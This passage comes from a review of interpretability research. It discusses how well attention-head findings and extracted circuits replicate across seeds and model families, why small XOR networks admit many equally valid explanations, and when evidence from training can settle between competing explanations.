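Trott then compared previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. These heads began to form at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, slightly earlier in the larger ones, but their positions varied. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. For seeds of the same size, the curves of strongest previous-token attention correlated at .99 on average. This correlation is weaker evidence of repeatability than it seems, because most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise between the same checkpoints will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

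The kind of head that matters can differ too, at least between model families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks in versions of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE with about a billion active parameters. One was indirect object identification, in which the model has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns and ablated each group. Accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

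| Heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Among the 12 combinations of task and model, Xu found no two in which the same kind of head was the main cause and had an effect of similar size. However, in OLMoE, previous-token heads were the main cause on three of the four tasks, and only the size of their effect differed.

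This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that the algorithm for this task stays stable in Pythia, with heads that copy the correct name at the final step. In Xu's experiment, ablating the heads that attend to the correct name helped Pythia. But ablating them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy from 90% to 38%, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. So the late heads matter, and ablating a single group understated their role. Xu's results still show that a head's attention pattern does not indicate how much a given model depends on it.

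*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, in which circuits that looked different did the same thing. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. Using tokens of different frequencies, the researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did this with an automated search that removes the connections with the least effect. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections.

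The connections found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with tokens from the same range returned different connections. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many equally good circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no differences, but a method that cannot detect real differences would have given the same result. To test their method, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so their conclusion does not extend to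 those.

These results affect any comparison of circuits from different checkpoints. If two searches of the same checkpoint return different connections, a difference between the circuits of two checkpoints may also come from the search. Park, Jeong and Kang, for instance, called a head emergent if it entered the circuit only after post-training. Repeated searches of the unchanged base model would show how many heads can enter by chance. Swapping circuits between checkpoints would then show whether the remaining differences affect what the circuits do.

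Descriptions of what a part of a model does therefore seem to replicate better than lists of heads or connections. They don't always replicate, since Xu found different kinds of heads at work in different model families. In the experiments on brackets and addition, even the rule a model learned could depend on the random seed.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if every run gave the same result, that result could have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that the researchers could test huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

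The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found 85 of these circuits. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. Next they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different arrangements, meaning that replacing a neuron's activation always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. Even a perfect result from activation patching may therefore fit more than one algorithm.

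Some of this variety is shallower than the numbers suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the formulas that fitted, 4 out of 56. The simplest two are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

Both formulas represent the same two facts in the same neurons and differ only in which fact is written in negative form. The other two formulas add redundant steps. Two neurons in this network also carried the same information, and each counted as a separate location.

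Other ambiguities arise because certain combinations of activations never occur. In one circuit, a neuron could be copying the first of its two inputs or computing "first or second". The two descriptions differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which cannot happen in this network. A researcher could force that combination by patching, but the result would describe a situation the network never encounters.

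Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. This number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but still left more than one. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function also had several explanations. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

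These networks had no attention and did not process language. Nobody could count every possible explanation of a transformer. The study by Bayat Makou and colleagues is the closest counterpart in language models, but it found different circuits for the same computation, which is not evidence for different algorithms.

### When evidence from training can decide

Two explanations may fit a finished model equally well but imply different things about how it developed. Whether an experiment on training can separate them depends on how they differ:

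| Difference between the explanations | Experiment on training | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| They require different data | Leave out data that only one of them needs | A third mechanism may succeed |
| One requires a part that forms late | Check whether the behaviour appeared earlier | The model may have switched mechanisms |
| They use different parts | Block one part from the start | The model may use the other part only because of the block |
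| They use two copies of the same information | Usually none | Both copies can form at the same time and from the same data |
| They give the same activations different names | None | Both make the same predictions |

Two-hop questions are a good example of the first case, because a lookup table and a chaining circuit differ on new combinations of facts. Leaving out data would be less useful in the XOR network. Without the example in which both inputs are 1, the training data would fit ordinary "or" equally well, so a failure on that example would not favour any of the formulas.

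If a part forms only after the behaviour has become reliable, the model's first successes cannot have depended on it, though it may still be essential in the finished model. Singh and colleagues' network, for example, relied on the labels in its prompt before it switched to a strategy that also used stored labels. An explanation of how an ability began that is correct for an early checkpoint can therefore be wrong for the final one.

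Some disagreements would remain after every such experiment, and researchers differ on whether this matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. Li and colleagues defend a similar view and treat an attention pattern as informative if it predicts a model's behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour. This standard is enough for forecasting but too weak for changing a model, as Li and colleagues' own bracket experiment illustrates. A developer who saw the more common type of head in models that followed the nesting rule might have tried to strengthen it, which would probably have made the models worse at applying the rule.
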